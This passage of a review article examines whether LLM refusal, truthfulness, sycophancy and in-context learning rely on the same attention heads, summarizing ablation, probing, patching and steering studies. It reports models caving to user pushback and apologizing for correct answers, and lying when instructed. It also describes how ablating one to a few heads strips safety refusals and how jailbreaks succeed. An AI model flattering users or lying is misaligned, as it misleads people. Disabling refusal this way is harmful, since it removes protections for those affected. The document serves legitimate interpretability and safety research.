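# Do refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and in-context learning use the same attention heads?

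## What is an attention head, and when does it count as belonging to a behavior?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which use small units called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A mid-sized model has about a thousand heads. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these networks produce their outputs, have linked small sets of heads to particular behaviors: declining harmful requests, answering truthfully, giving in to a user who is wrong, and picking up facts or tasks from the prompt.

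In practice, it matters whether an engineer can adjust one of these sets of heads without changing the other behaviors. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 4% of heads noticeably affected sycophantic replies, and they retrained only those. Sycophancy fell, with little loss in reasoning, arithmetic or code generation. These results don't show whether the retrained model also refused fewer harmful requests or answered less truthfully.

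Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, zeroed 1,000 individual weights in each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the weights using only examples of the model giving in to a user. The edited models gave in less and kept most of their general ability, but they also became less likely to fix a wrong answer when a reliable source supplied the right one. Because they edited scattered weights rather than whole heads, their result does not answer the engineer's question, but it shows the kind of side effect to look for.

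### How a head computes its output

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds to it. A layer contains a group of attention heads working in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer can be treated as independent, each adding its own vector to the stream. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives exactly the same output.

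Each head has four learned matrices. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current position's vector into a query $q_i$, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key $k_j$. Their dot products, scaled and passed through a softmax (a function that converts scores into positive weights adding up to one), give the attention weights $A_{ij}$: how much position $i$ draws from position $j$. The head then averages the values $W_V x_j$ using those weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. One head's contribution at position $i$ is therefore

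$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the width of the head. The layer adds these contributions together and puts the total into the residual stream.

In the formula, the attention weights determine where a head reads from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it carries over. The two can vary separately. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, whereas the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore easily write into separate parts of the stream and never interact. But 64 dimensions are plenty for a single head to write quite different things on different prompts.

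A typical model with about 8 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines models with as few as 208 heads (Gemma-2-2B) and as many as 5,120 (the 70-billion-parameter Llamas). Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L15H6 is head 6 in layer 15. In some models, heads are not fully separate. Mistral and Llama-2-70B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. In those models, Chen and colleagues could retrain only a chosen head's query and output matrices without also changing other heads.

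### The four behaviors

A model refuses when, for example, a user asks how to build a pipe bomb and it replies that it cannot help. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, describe safety training as raising the probability of stock phrases such as "I cannot" after a harmful request. They score models by the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, which is slightly different because a model that outputs only nonsense avoids harmful answers without using a refusal phrase.

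Truthfulness means giving correct answers. If a user asks what shape medieval scholars thought the Earth was, a truthful model answers that they thought it was round, rather than repeating the myth that they thought it was flat. The question comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this set to look for truthfulness heads in *Inference-Time Intervention*, and they stress that it covers only one aspect of telling the truth. "I have no comment" can count as a truthful answer, so the usual score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Without that correction, a model could score very well by declining every question, and it would be hard to tell a gain in truthfulness from a gain in refusal.

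Honesty is a separate property from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief $B$ as its consistent answer to neutral questions, and compares it with the truth $T$ and with the statement $S$ that the model makes under pressure. A model is accurate when $B = T$, and it lies when $S \neq B$ in a setting where the listener is meant to accept $S$. For example, a model is accurate but dishonest if it puts the 2020 US poverty rate at about 11% in reply to a neutral question, then writes in a press release that the rate was below 5%. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A head whose output differs between true and false statements might matter for either property, and the difference alone does not show which.

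*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of sycophancy. A user asks whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, and the model correctly answers humans. When the user doubts this and asks whether it is sure, the model apologizes and switches to *Stegosaurus*. Genadi and colleagues challenged the small model Gemma-3-4B in this way on TruthfulQA, and it went from right to wrong on 21% of questions. It went from wrong to right on another 11%, so yielding to pushback is sometimes correct.

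A model can apologize for an answer without changing it. Chen and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions but changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.11%. Heads selected for their effect on the apology may therefore not be the ones that change the answer.

All of this is factual sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as a shift toward a user's unsupported false belief from the answer the model would otherwise give. Sycophantic agreement with opinions is harder to measure because there is no correct answer for the model to abandon, for example when it agrees with a user that a tax is unfair. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) treats this as its central measurement problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers use the same word for endorsing false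 claims, taking the user's side in personal conflicts and backing the user's politics. The shared name may be misleading, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy has a common mechanism with overpraising a user's work or validating a user's moral views.

The remaining behavior is use of the prompt itself, which includes retrieval and in-context learning. In retrieval, the model finds information in the prompt and copies it into its answer, such as a locker code mentioned near the start of a long document and asked for at the end. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might label a few favorable film reviews "foo" and a few hostile ones "bar", then give the model a new review to label. Shapira and colleagues used a test of this type, with arbitrary tokens as labels. Their edit weakened updating from reliable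 sources but left performance on this test essentially unchanged. So at least in these two models, an edit can make the model worse at accepting corrections without making it worse at learning labels from examples, even though both abilities depend on the prompt.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a head's output on many labeled examples. Li and colleagues fitted one probe per head, of the form $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$, on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that any later part of the model uses it.

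A probe can detect a behavior accurately in a part of the model where intervening does little to change that behavior. In Gemma-3-4B, Genadi and colleagues trained probes on MLP outputs that detected sycophancy with up to 97.3% accuracy. When they shifted the MLP activations away from sycophancy, the model still abandoned 43.9% of its initially correct answers, slightly more than the 40.7% without intervention. The same kind of shift in selected attention heads reduced the figure to 34.4%. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found something similar in Gemma-2-9B-it. Three styles of sycophancy were perfectly distinguishable at layer 18, yet deleting the distinguishing information there barely affected the output. The same deletion several layers later had about 80 times as much effect.

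Ablation is more direct because it removes a head's contribution and tests whether the behavior changes. Researchers usually set the head's output to zero or replace it with its average over a set of prompts. Zhou and colleagues instead shrank the query or key matrix until the head attended equally to every available token, and separately shrank the value matrix until the head output almost nothing. Flattening the attention consistently harmed safety more than shrinking the value matrix did. A head's apparent importance therefore depends partly on how researchers ablate it.

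When ablating a head changes a behavior, the model was depending on that head for those prompts, but the head need not be specific to the behavior. A head that tracks which words came from the user would probably matter for sycophancy and for many other behaviors. Ablation experiments therefore need controls. For example, Shapira and colleagues ran general benchmarks after their edit and also zeroed a random set of weights of matching number and size.

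A null result is also weak evidence, because other heads may compensate for the missing one. Jain and colleagues found pairs of heads that compensated for each other. Pandey found that averaging out a set of heads had a clear effect in Mistral-7B but that the same test failed at 70 billion parameters, which he attributes to redundancy in larger models.

Patching replaces a head's activation with the one it has on a different prompt. Chen and colleagues took a reference prompt in which the user says "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and a counterfactual prompt in which the user says "I do think that is true, are you sure?" They ran the model on both and stored every component's output. Then they reran the reference prompt with one head's output swapped for its counterfactual version, and measured the share of the score going to an apology as opposed to "Yes, I'm sure":

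$$F = \frac{y(\text{apology})}{y(\text{apology}) + y(\text{standing firm})}, \qquad s = \frac{F_{\text{swapped}} - F_{\text{original}}}{F_{\text{original}}}$$

A clearly negative average $s$ means the head had been pushing the output toward the apology. Ordinary activation patching recomputes everything downstream of the swap, so the score mixes direct and indirect effects. Chen and colleagues instead froze all the other components at their original values, which isolates the head's direct route to the output. This is a case of path patching, which can also trace a route from one head to another.

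Patching gives causal evidence, but only for the chosen pair of prompts. Anything a head does the same way on both prompts cancels out, even if the behavior requires it. Here the prompts differ by a single negation, so patching picks out heads that respond to disagreement.

The last kind of evidence comes from watching what heads do without intervening. One can look at attention patterns. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads with the best sycophancy probes against the 32 with the worst, and found that the former concentrated on the later part of the dialogue, including the user's expression of doubt. They treat this as a correlation, sensibly, since the attention weights show where a head reads and leave open what it writes. One can also measure the writing itself. Pandey's write norm is

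$$w = \left\lVert W_O\,(\bar v^{+} - \bar v^{-}) \right\rVert_2$$

where $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are the head's average outputs, before the output matrix, on two contrasting sets of prompts. A large value shows that the head writes something different in the two cases. It does not show that the difference has consequences, although Pandey reports that patching gave the same ranking of heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some heads also seem to respond to many contrasts: those Pandey selected using unrelated contrasts, such as sentiment or topic, still coincided with the sycophancy heads more often than chance would predict. And because the write norm is a length, it discards all information about which way the vector points.

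### Sharing a head and sharing a direction

Which way it points turns out to matter a good deal. A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. Researchers get one either from the weights of a probe or by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Steering then changes behavior by adding the direction back in while the model runs. In the method of Li and colleagues, the output of each selected head becomes

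$$W_O\,(r + \alpha \sigma \theta)$$

where $r$ is the head's result before the output matrix, $\theta$ is the truthful direction for that head, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, at some cost in helpfulness as $\alpha$ grew.

Successful steering shows that a direction can produce a behavior, but not that the model normally relies on it. When Jain and colleagues added eight directions associated with flattering, approval-seeking agreement to a neutral run, they recovered 98% of the corresponding shift in behavior. But removing mode-specific directions from already sycophantic runs changed the output by less than 7%.

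Two behaviors can share heads without sharing directions. Suppose one head writes along $d_1$ when a user is wrong and along a perpendicular direction $d_2$ when a request is harmful. Any study that ranks heads by importance will list this head under both behaviors, and ablating it could disrupt both. But steering it along $d_1$ leaves its component along $d_2$ unchanged. Pandey calls sharing heads and sharing directions logically independent, and reports a real case in which agreement with opinions and factual sycophancy use many of the same heads but nearly perpendicular directions.

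Conversely, two different heads, perhaps in different layers, can write along the same direction. The residual stream adds their outputs together, so a later layer that reads the total cannot separate their contributions. To check for this using the directions Li and colleagues found, one has to pass them through $W_O$ before comparing them across heads, because each direction lies in its own head's small space.

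If sycophancy and refusal share heads but not directions, retraining those heads is risky, and steering within them is safer. If they share a direction but not heads, steering the residual stream changes both behaviors, so it is safer to edit only the sycophancy heads, which leaves the refusal heads writing as before. Neither method is guaranteed to keep the behaviors separate, because the MLPs in later layers are nonlinear and two directions that start out perpendicular can still affect the same words.

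## Which heads have been tied to refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy?

Counting the heads that two behaviors share requires a list of heads for each behavior. Several teams have made such lists, but the results depend heavily on the method. In Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, Zhou and colleagues found refusal heads mainly in the early layers, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found them in the middle and upper layers.

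### Refusal

The obvious way to find refusal heads is to remove each head in turn, let the model respond to a large set of harmful requests, and count the refusals. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this would take about 850 GPU-hours for a model with 1,024 heads. They devised a cheaper score that needs only the model's next-token probabilities, and called it the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$,

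$$\mathrm{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p(q;\theta)\;\|\;p(q;\theta \setminus h)\,\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the intact model and $\theta \setminus h$ is the model with that head ablated. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. A head therefore scores highly if ablating it greatly changes how the model is likely to begin its reply.

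The score has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a shift toward compliance from a shift toward gibberish. Zhou and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because safety-trained models refuse in nearly uniform wording, so a reply that departs from the usual opening is probably not a refusal. They checked this by generating full replies after ablating the top-scoring head for each request, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. The average share of harmful requests answered rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b-v1.5.

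These shares come from a keyword test. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" and "illegal" but also "However" and "In fact". Other replies count as harmful unless they are very short or repetitive. The test therefore counts a harmful reply containing "However" as safe and a harmless reply with none of the phrases as harmful. The jump from 0.04 to 0.64 is too large for these misclassifications to explain, but they make small differences between heads less reliable.

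A head that matters for one request may not matter for others, so Zhou and colleagues also defined a version of the score for a whole set of requests $Q$. They run the model on every request, take the activation at the top layer each time, and stack the results into a matrix. A singular value decomposition then extracts the main patterns in that matrix, in order of size. They keep the first $r$ patterns, written $U_\theta$, repeat the process with one head ablated to get $U_{\setminus h}$, and measure how far the two sets of patterns have rotated apart:

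$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_i = \cos^{-1} \sigma_i\!\left(U_\theta^{\top} U_{\setminus h}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product and $\phi_i$ is the corresponding angle, which is zero if ablating the head leaves that pattern in place. The calculation uses only harmful requests, so a head that changes the model's representation of every prompt, harmful or not, would also score highly.

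A search called Sahara looks for heads that work together. It selects the top-scoring head, keeps it ablated while rescoring all the others, adds the highest-scoring of those, and repeats this to build a group of up to about five heads. Because the search is greedy and never undoes an earlier choice, it can miss a pair of heads that matter only in combination. It takes about six GPU-hours.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, most of the effect came from a single head. On a test set called Malicious Instruct, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 0.63 when one head was ablated and by 0.72 when three were. With five heads ablated, the increase fell to 0.66 because the model produced more nonsense. Zhou and colleagues also ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time and found that the great majority had a negligible effect. Vicuna's refusals depended less on a single head. Ablating its top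 head raised the share by only 0.13 on the same test set, and ablating more heads added almost nothing.

All of these figures come from ablating heads by flattening their attention. Zhou and colleagues also ranked the heads of the same model, Llama-2-7b-chat, by shrinking the value matrix instead, with the same requests and scoring formula. The new top ten had minimal overlap with the old one, and ablating the top heads raised the share by only 0.01 to 0.03 on Malicious Instruct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that refusal heads matter because they pick out particular information in the request. Some of the damage may also come from the ablation method, because a head with flattened attention still writes to the residual stream, and the average of the whole prompt that it writes may be misleading.

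Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna are both fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b, so their heads can be compared one by one. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overlap between the two models' top ten heads, whichever way they ablated the heads, but they show it in a diagram and don't give a count. Two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average ($10 \times 10 / 1{,}024$), so even two or three shared heads would be well above chance.

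They then replaced only the attention weights in Llama-2-7b-chat with the base model's. The hybrid was almost as safe as the original. This suggests that the heads acquired their role before safety training, which mainly changed how other parts of the model respond to the heads' outputs. If so, "refusal head" may be a misleading name for a head that would detect the same kinds of content even in a model that never refused anything. Such a head could easily serve other behaviors too.

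Ablating the refusal heads had little effect on five standard tests of reading comprehension and reasoning. But none of those tests measures sycophancy or resistance to popular misconceptions, so the results do not show whether the heads matter for the other behaviors discussed here.

Huang and colleagues took a more direct approach. They computed a refusal direction $r$ by subtracting the average residual stream on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Each head's score is the size of its output $O_h$ along that direction at the last token of a harmful prompt:

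$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Unlike Ships, this score uses a comparison with harmless prompts. It also ignores the sign of a head's effect, so a head that pushes against refusal can rank as highly as one that pushes toward it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, several heads ranked near the top for all 50 test prompts. Ablating the top-ranked heads made harmful replies much more common in all four models tested, although the "few" heads ablated numbered in the dozens, rather than one to three.

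The two methods may disagree over layers because they detect different stages of the same process. Ships measures the total effect of removing a head, including the resulting changes in later layers. The score that Huang and colleagues use measures only what a head itself writes along the refusal direction. An early head could mark a word as dangerous without writing along that direction, and later heads could use that signal to push the output toward a refusal. Neither team tested this by tracing a path from the early heads to the later ones.

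The results also depend on how replies are judged. When Huang and colleagues ablated more than 100 heads in Qwen-7B-Chat, the model increasingly replied that it was sorry but did not understand the question. At 200 heads, 46% of replies were like this. Huang and colleagues used another language model to judge harmfulness, and they treated these replies as a sign of confusion rather than recovered safety. Zhou and colleagues' keyword test would have counted them all as refusals, because "sorry" is on its list.

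Huang and colleagues also showed that training can spread refusal across more heads. They randomly switched off half of the heads in every layer while training the model to refuse 256 harmful instructions, and left all the heads on while training it on ordinary ones. After this head-level dropout, harmful replies increased much more slowly as they ablated heads. Several known jailbreak attacks that had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time succeeded at most 21% of the time. Scores on TruthfulQA changed by less than half a percentage point in each of the four models. This is only mild evidence that one can reorganize refusal across the heads without disturbing truthfulness, because the training also rewarded the model for reproducing its original replies to ordinary instructions, which would tend to preserve its other behavior.

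### Truthfulness

Inference-Time Intervention (2023) used the first generation of LLaMA models. It remains a reference point because later work borrowed its basic method of selecting a small number of heads and pushing their outputs in a chosen direction. Li and colleagues started from the observation that a probe reading LLaMA-7B's internal activations could identify true answers on TruthfulQA about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave them. The activations seemed to contain information that the model's answers did not reflect.

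They ran each question through the model with one of its true or false answers attached, and trained a probe on each head's output at the last token. They treated the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, just under 5% of the total, as the truthfulness heads. Because the model read these answers instead of writing them, this method selects heads by how they respond to true and false text.

For each selected head, Li and colleagues tried steering along both the probe's weights and the difference between the averages for true and false answers. The difference of averages worked better, even though the probe's direction is the one that best separates true from false answers. It raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's direction. Random directions gave 31.2%, so the gains did not come merely from disturbing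 the heads.

Finally, they add the direction to each selected head's output at every token the model writes. They scale the shift by the standard deviation, so heads whose outputs normally vary more are shifted further. In their main setting the multiplier $\alpha$ was 15, and a shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head far outside its normal range. This is another reason why successful steering doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses these directions when it answers.

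LLaMA-7B's combined score rose from 30.5% to 43.5% with heads and directions fitted on 5% of the questions. Putting worked examples in the prompt did better, at 49.5%, and doing both gave 51.4%. The gains were larger in models already tuned to follow instructions, such as Vicuna, which rose from 51.5% to 74.0%.

Vicuna's truthfulness alone rose even more, from 55.6% to 88.6%. Since the combined score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, these figures imply that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Some of the extra truthfulness therefore came from answers that asserted less. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off in LLaMA-7B, where a stronger intervention made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. An intervention aimed at truthfulness can thus make a model more reluctant to answer, although declining to comment on a trivia question differs from refusing a harmful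 request.

Li and colleagues got a best combined score of 42.3% when they shifted only the top 48 heads, compared with 35.4% when they shifted every head and 39.2% when they chose individual activation values from across the network without regard to heads. This supports concentrating the intervention on some heads, but it is weaker evidence that those particular heads are special, because neither alternative was a random set of 48.

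The directions did transfer somewhat to other tests. Using them without refitting raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and from 46.6% to 51.3% on a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

Since 2023, researchers have continued to steer selected heads but have become more doubtful about using probes to select them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *CauSM* that a probe is not connected to the model's behavior on the task itself. The MLP results from Genadi and colleagues support this doubt, because their probes were accurate on MLPs but MLPs were a poor place to intervene. Researchers also now distinguish more carefully between saying false things by mistake and saying them on purpose, a distinction that TruthfulQA does not make.

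### Lying on instruction

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, built their experiment around that distinction. They ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions, once plainly and once with an instruction to lie, and define

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{told to lie})$$

where $P(\text{truth})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In the terms of the MASK benchmark, the plain question gets at the model's belief, and the instruction puts pressure on its statement. For the head search, they kept only questions on which the model hallucinated less than 10% of the time and lied more than 90% of the time. This ensures that the model knows the answer and can also withhold it.

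Their search is greedy, like Sahara, but it optimizes the behavior itself rather than a change in representation. They set each head's output to zero in turn, select the head whose removal reduces lying most, then repeat the search with that head removed. After they removed 12 of the 1,024 heads, the model gave false answers when told to lie only about as often as it hallucinated when asked plainly. Given how they chose the questions, this means the rate of false answers fell from above 90% to roughly 10% or less.

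The effect also appeared in an example of a longer answer. When asked to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described him as the founder of Amazon.

These heads may have more to do with following instructions than with deception. Chat models place a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. Huan and colleagues blocked attention at different layers and found that information about the subject of the question reaches those tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The result then reaches the last token before the reply around layer 13. Interfering with the formatting tokens made little difference when the model answered truthfully.

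Huan and colleagues take this as evidence of machinery specific to lying, but they compare a question that has an unusual instruction with one that has none. The model might well use the same heads to combine a subject with other instructions that override its default answer, such as spelling the answer backward or giving the second most famous example instead of the first. If so, removing those heads would make the model ignore instructions of this kind, and it would return to true answers only because they are its default.

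The 12-head result is for Llama only, and there is less evidence from other models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Huan and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time in three layers and again found that only a few had much effect on lying.

These lying heads were identified by a different criterion from the truthfulness heads in Inference-Time Intervention. Li and colleagues looked for heads that respond differently to true and false text, regardless of which the model would have preferred to say. Huan and colleagues looked for heads whose removal stops the model from giving false answers on command. A head could easily meet one criterion without meeting the other. The lying heads may be closer to sycophancy, where the model also gives an answer that conflicts with what it would otherwise say. Pandey reports that lying and sycophancy share heads.

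### Sycophancy

Chen and colleagues found their sycophancy heads by path patching between conversations where the user doubts the model's answer, asking "Are you sure?", and conversations where the user agrees with the answer.

Even the heads that stood out, about 4% of the total, had small effects individually. In Llama-2-13B Chat, swapping the most influential head reduced the score for apologizing by 5.1%, and swapping another reduced it by 3.8%. The effect was more concentrated for refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, where ablating a single head made the model answer most harmful requests. The measurements are not equivalent, though, because ablation also captures a head's indirect effects.

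The selected heads attend to the user's objection. At the last token before the reply, the top 64 heads placed an average of 46% of their attention on the objection and the formatting tokens after it, compared with 15% for the other heads. The remaining 54% went to the rest of the conversation, so these heads also gather information from elsewhere in the prompt, and ablating them would interfere with that too.

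Chen and colleagues confirmed that the heads mattered by ablating them one after another, replacing each head's output with its average over the conversations in which the user agreed. Apologies fell from 100% of replies to 18%, but accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to either 40% or 44% (the paper reports both figures).

They then retrained only these heads, a method they call pinpoint tuning, on conversations in which the model stands by its correct answers and apologizes for and corrects its wrong ones. They tuned 32 heads in the 7-billion-parameter models, 64 in Llama-2-13B and 192 in Llama-2-70B. Before tuning, Llama-2-13B kept 18.9% of its correct answers when challenged. Pinpoint tuning raised this to 86.7%, slightly more than the 84.1% achieved by retraining the whole model on the same data. The two methods differed more in their side effects. Retraining the whole model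 reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 33.9% to 25.3%, while it was 35.5% after pinpoint tuning.

Chen and colleagues also ran a control that makes it much less certain that the model's sycophancy is located in these 64 heads. They tuned 64 random heads instead, repeating this five times, and the model kept 74.1% of its correct answers on average. Tuning random heads therefore gave about 81% of the improvement from tuning the selected heads. The selected heads gave better and more reliable results, but most of the improvement did not depend on selecting those heads.

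A simple explanation is that training can give a head a function it did not have before. If 64 heads anywhere in the network can be trained to reduce sycophancy, the success of tuning is weak evidence about where sycophancy was originally located. The patching and ablation results are better evidence because they test the model before tuning.

Preserving general ability also doesn't require choosing the right heads. When Chen and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that trains small adjustments throughout a network, the model kept 79.7% of its correct answers and scored 37.9% on the arithmetic test, higher than after pinpoint tuning. Keeping the change small seems to protect other abilities, wherever the change is made.

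Pinpoint tuning had little effect on sycophancy about opinions. On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, Llama-2-13B chose the answer matching the user's stated view 83.5% of the time before tuning and 81.3% afterward. Retraining the entire model lowered the rate only slightly further, to 80.7%. The training data contained only factual disputes, so the data, rather than the choice of heads, may be the reason. Either way, the heads found using "Are you sure?" conversations have been tied to only one kind of sycophancy.

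Li, Tang and colleagues propose a different way to find the heads. They treat sycophancy as a false association between the user's opinion and the correct answer. Changing the opinion should make no difference to the answer, so they look for a weighting of the heads under which it makes as little difference as possible. They freeze the model, give each head an adjustable weight, and solve

$$\min_{W}\;\max_{\bar{X}_P}\;\; L(X_P) + \gamma\,\big|\,L(X_P) - L(\bar{X}_P)\,\big|$$

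where $W$ contains the head weights, $X_P$ is the part of the prompt that expresses the user's opinion, $\bar{X}_P$ is an altered version of it, and $L$ is the usual loss for predicting the right answer. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure alternates between finding the altered opinion that changes the loss most and adjusting the weights to reduce that change. Because it trains all the weights together, it can take account of how heads combine, which path patching one head at a time cannot.

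They then use the weights to rank the heads by how closely each is related to sycophancy. They can remove the top heads, or leave them in place and shift their outputs, replacing a head's contribution with

$$W_O\,\big(r - \lambda\,|w_h|\,d_h\big)$$

where $r$ is the head's result before the output matrix, $w_h$ is its learned weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The direction $d_h$ is the difference between the head's activations with the original opinion and with the altered one. This is close to Inference-Time Intervention, except that the direction comes from the user's opinion and not from the truth of the answer.

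Their experiments are unusually helpful for comparing selection methods because they test three in the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The test used TruthfulQA questions with a correct or incorrect hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". The unmodified model answered 40.2% of the questions truthfully on average. Removing ten heads raised this to 44.7% when linear probes chose the heads, 45.7% when path patching did, and 47.2% when the new method did. Shifting heads instead of removing them gave 48.1%.

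The differences were larger for the type of hint that did the most harm, where the baseline was 23.2% and the three sets of removals gave 23.8%, 25.4% and 31.0%. On free-form TruthfulQA questions followed by "Are you sure?", however, removing the heads found by path patching gave 42.1%, slightly better than the 41.9% from removing those found by the new method. A method tends to find the heads that matter for the contrast it was given, and Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that path patching has an advantage here because it selects heads using that same objection.

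These results do not show how many heads the three lists share, because removing different heads could lead to similar accuracy. The pinpoint tuning study included a control with random heads, but the main comparison does not report accuracy after removing ten random heads, which would be useful to know. Removing more than about 32 heads reduced accuracy under all three methods, so removing more heads can do little to make up for a poor ranking.

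### Comparing the lists

| Behavior and study | Contrast | Selection method | Number of heads | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Zhou and colleagues | Harmful requests only, with each head intact or ablated | Change in output or representation (Ships), then greedy search (Sahara) | 1 to 5 | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b-v1.5 |
| Refusal, Huang and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts | Size of the head's output along the refusal direction | Up to 200 ablated | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat, Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
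| Truthfulness, Li and colleagues | True and false answers to TruthfulQA questions | Probe accuracy | 48 | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca, Vicuna |
| Lying, Huan and colleagues | Instruction to lie, with each head intact or zeroed | Greedy search for the largest drop in lying | 12 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Sycophancy, Chen and colleagues | User objects to an answer or agrees with it | Path patching | 32, 64 or 192, by model size | Llama-2-7B, 13B and 70B Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
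| Sycophancy, Li, Tang and colleagues | User's stated opinion and an altered version | Learned weight for each head | 10 removed or 48 shifted | Llama-2-7B-Chat |

These lists are hard to compare because they don't all come from the same model. The fifth head in layer 10 of one model has no particular connection to the head in the same position in a separately trained model. Four of the six studies include Llama-2-7B-Chat, so one could at least compare refusal heads with sycophancy heads in that model. But the main truthfulness list comes from the original LLaMA-7B, and the lying list comes from Llama-3.1. The papers also name only a handful of individual heads in their text, which limits what a reader can check by hand.

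The lists also differ greatly in length. A list of 12 lying heads can share at most 12 heads with a list of 48, however closely related the behaviors are. With only three refusal heads, one more or one fewer match changes the shared fraction by a third.

The studies also measure heads at different points in the text. Li and colleagues measured each head at the end of an answer they had supplied, while Huang and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A head that is active just before the model replies might be inactive by the end of the answer. It would then appear on only one list, even if it affects both behaviors.

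The selection method is the hardest difference to correct for, because it can change almost the whole list of heads even when the behavior and the model stay the same. Zhou and colleagues' top ten refusal heads changed almost entirely when they switched from one type of ablation to another. So if a list of refusal heads from Sahara and a list of sycophancy heads from path patching had no heads in common, the methods alone could be the reason. A large overlap would also be hard to interpret, since heads that carry a lot of information of every kind tend to score well on many tests. A fair comparison needs the same model, selection method and list length for both behaviors.

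## Which heads carry retrieval and in-context learning?

Research on in-context learning compares two equally sized sets of heads, ranked in the same model, and uses ablations to separate their effects. The lists above do not allow such a comparison. The two sets are induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying earlier text, and function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Retrieval heads, which find facts in long documents, come from a separate line of research.

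### Induction heads

Suppose a prompt contains "Dr Okafor was late, so Dr", and each word is a single token. At the second "Dr", an induction head attends to "Okafor", the token that followed the first "Dr", and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. The general pattern is $[A][B] \dots [A] \to [B]$. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies each token's identity one position forward, so the vector at "Okafor" records that the previous token was "Dr". The induction head's query matches that record.

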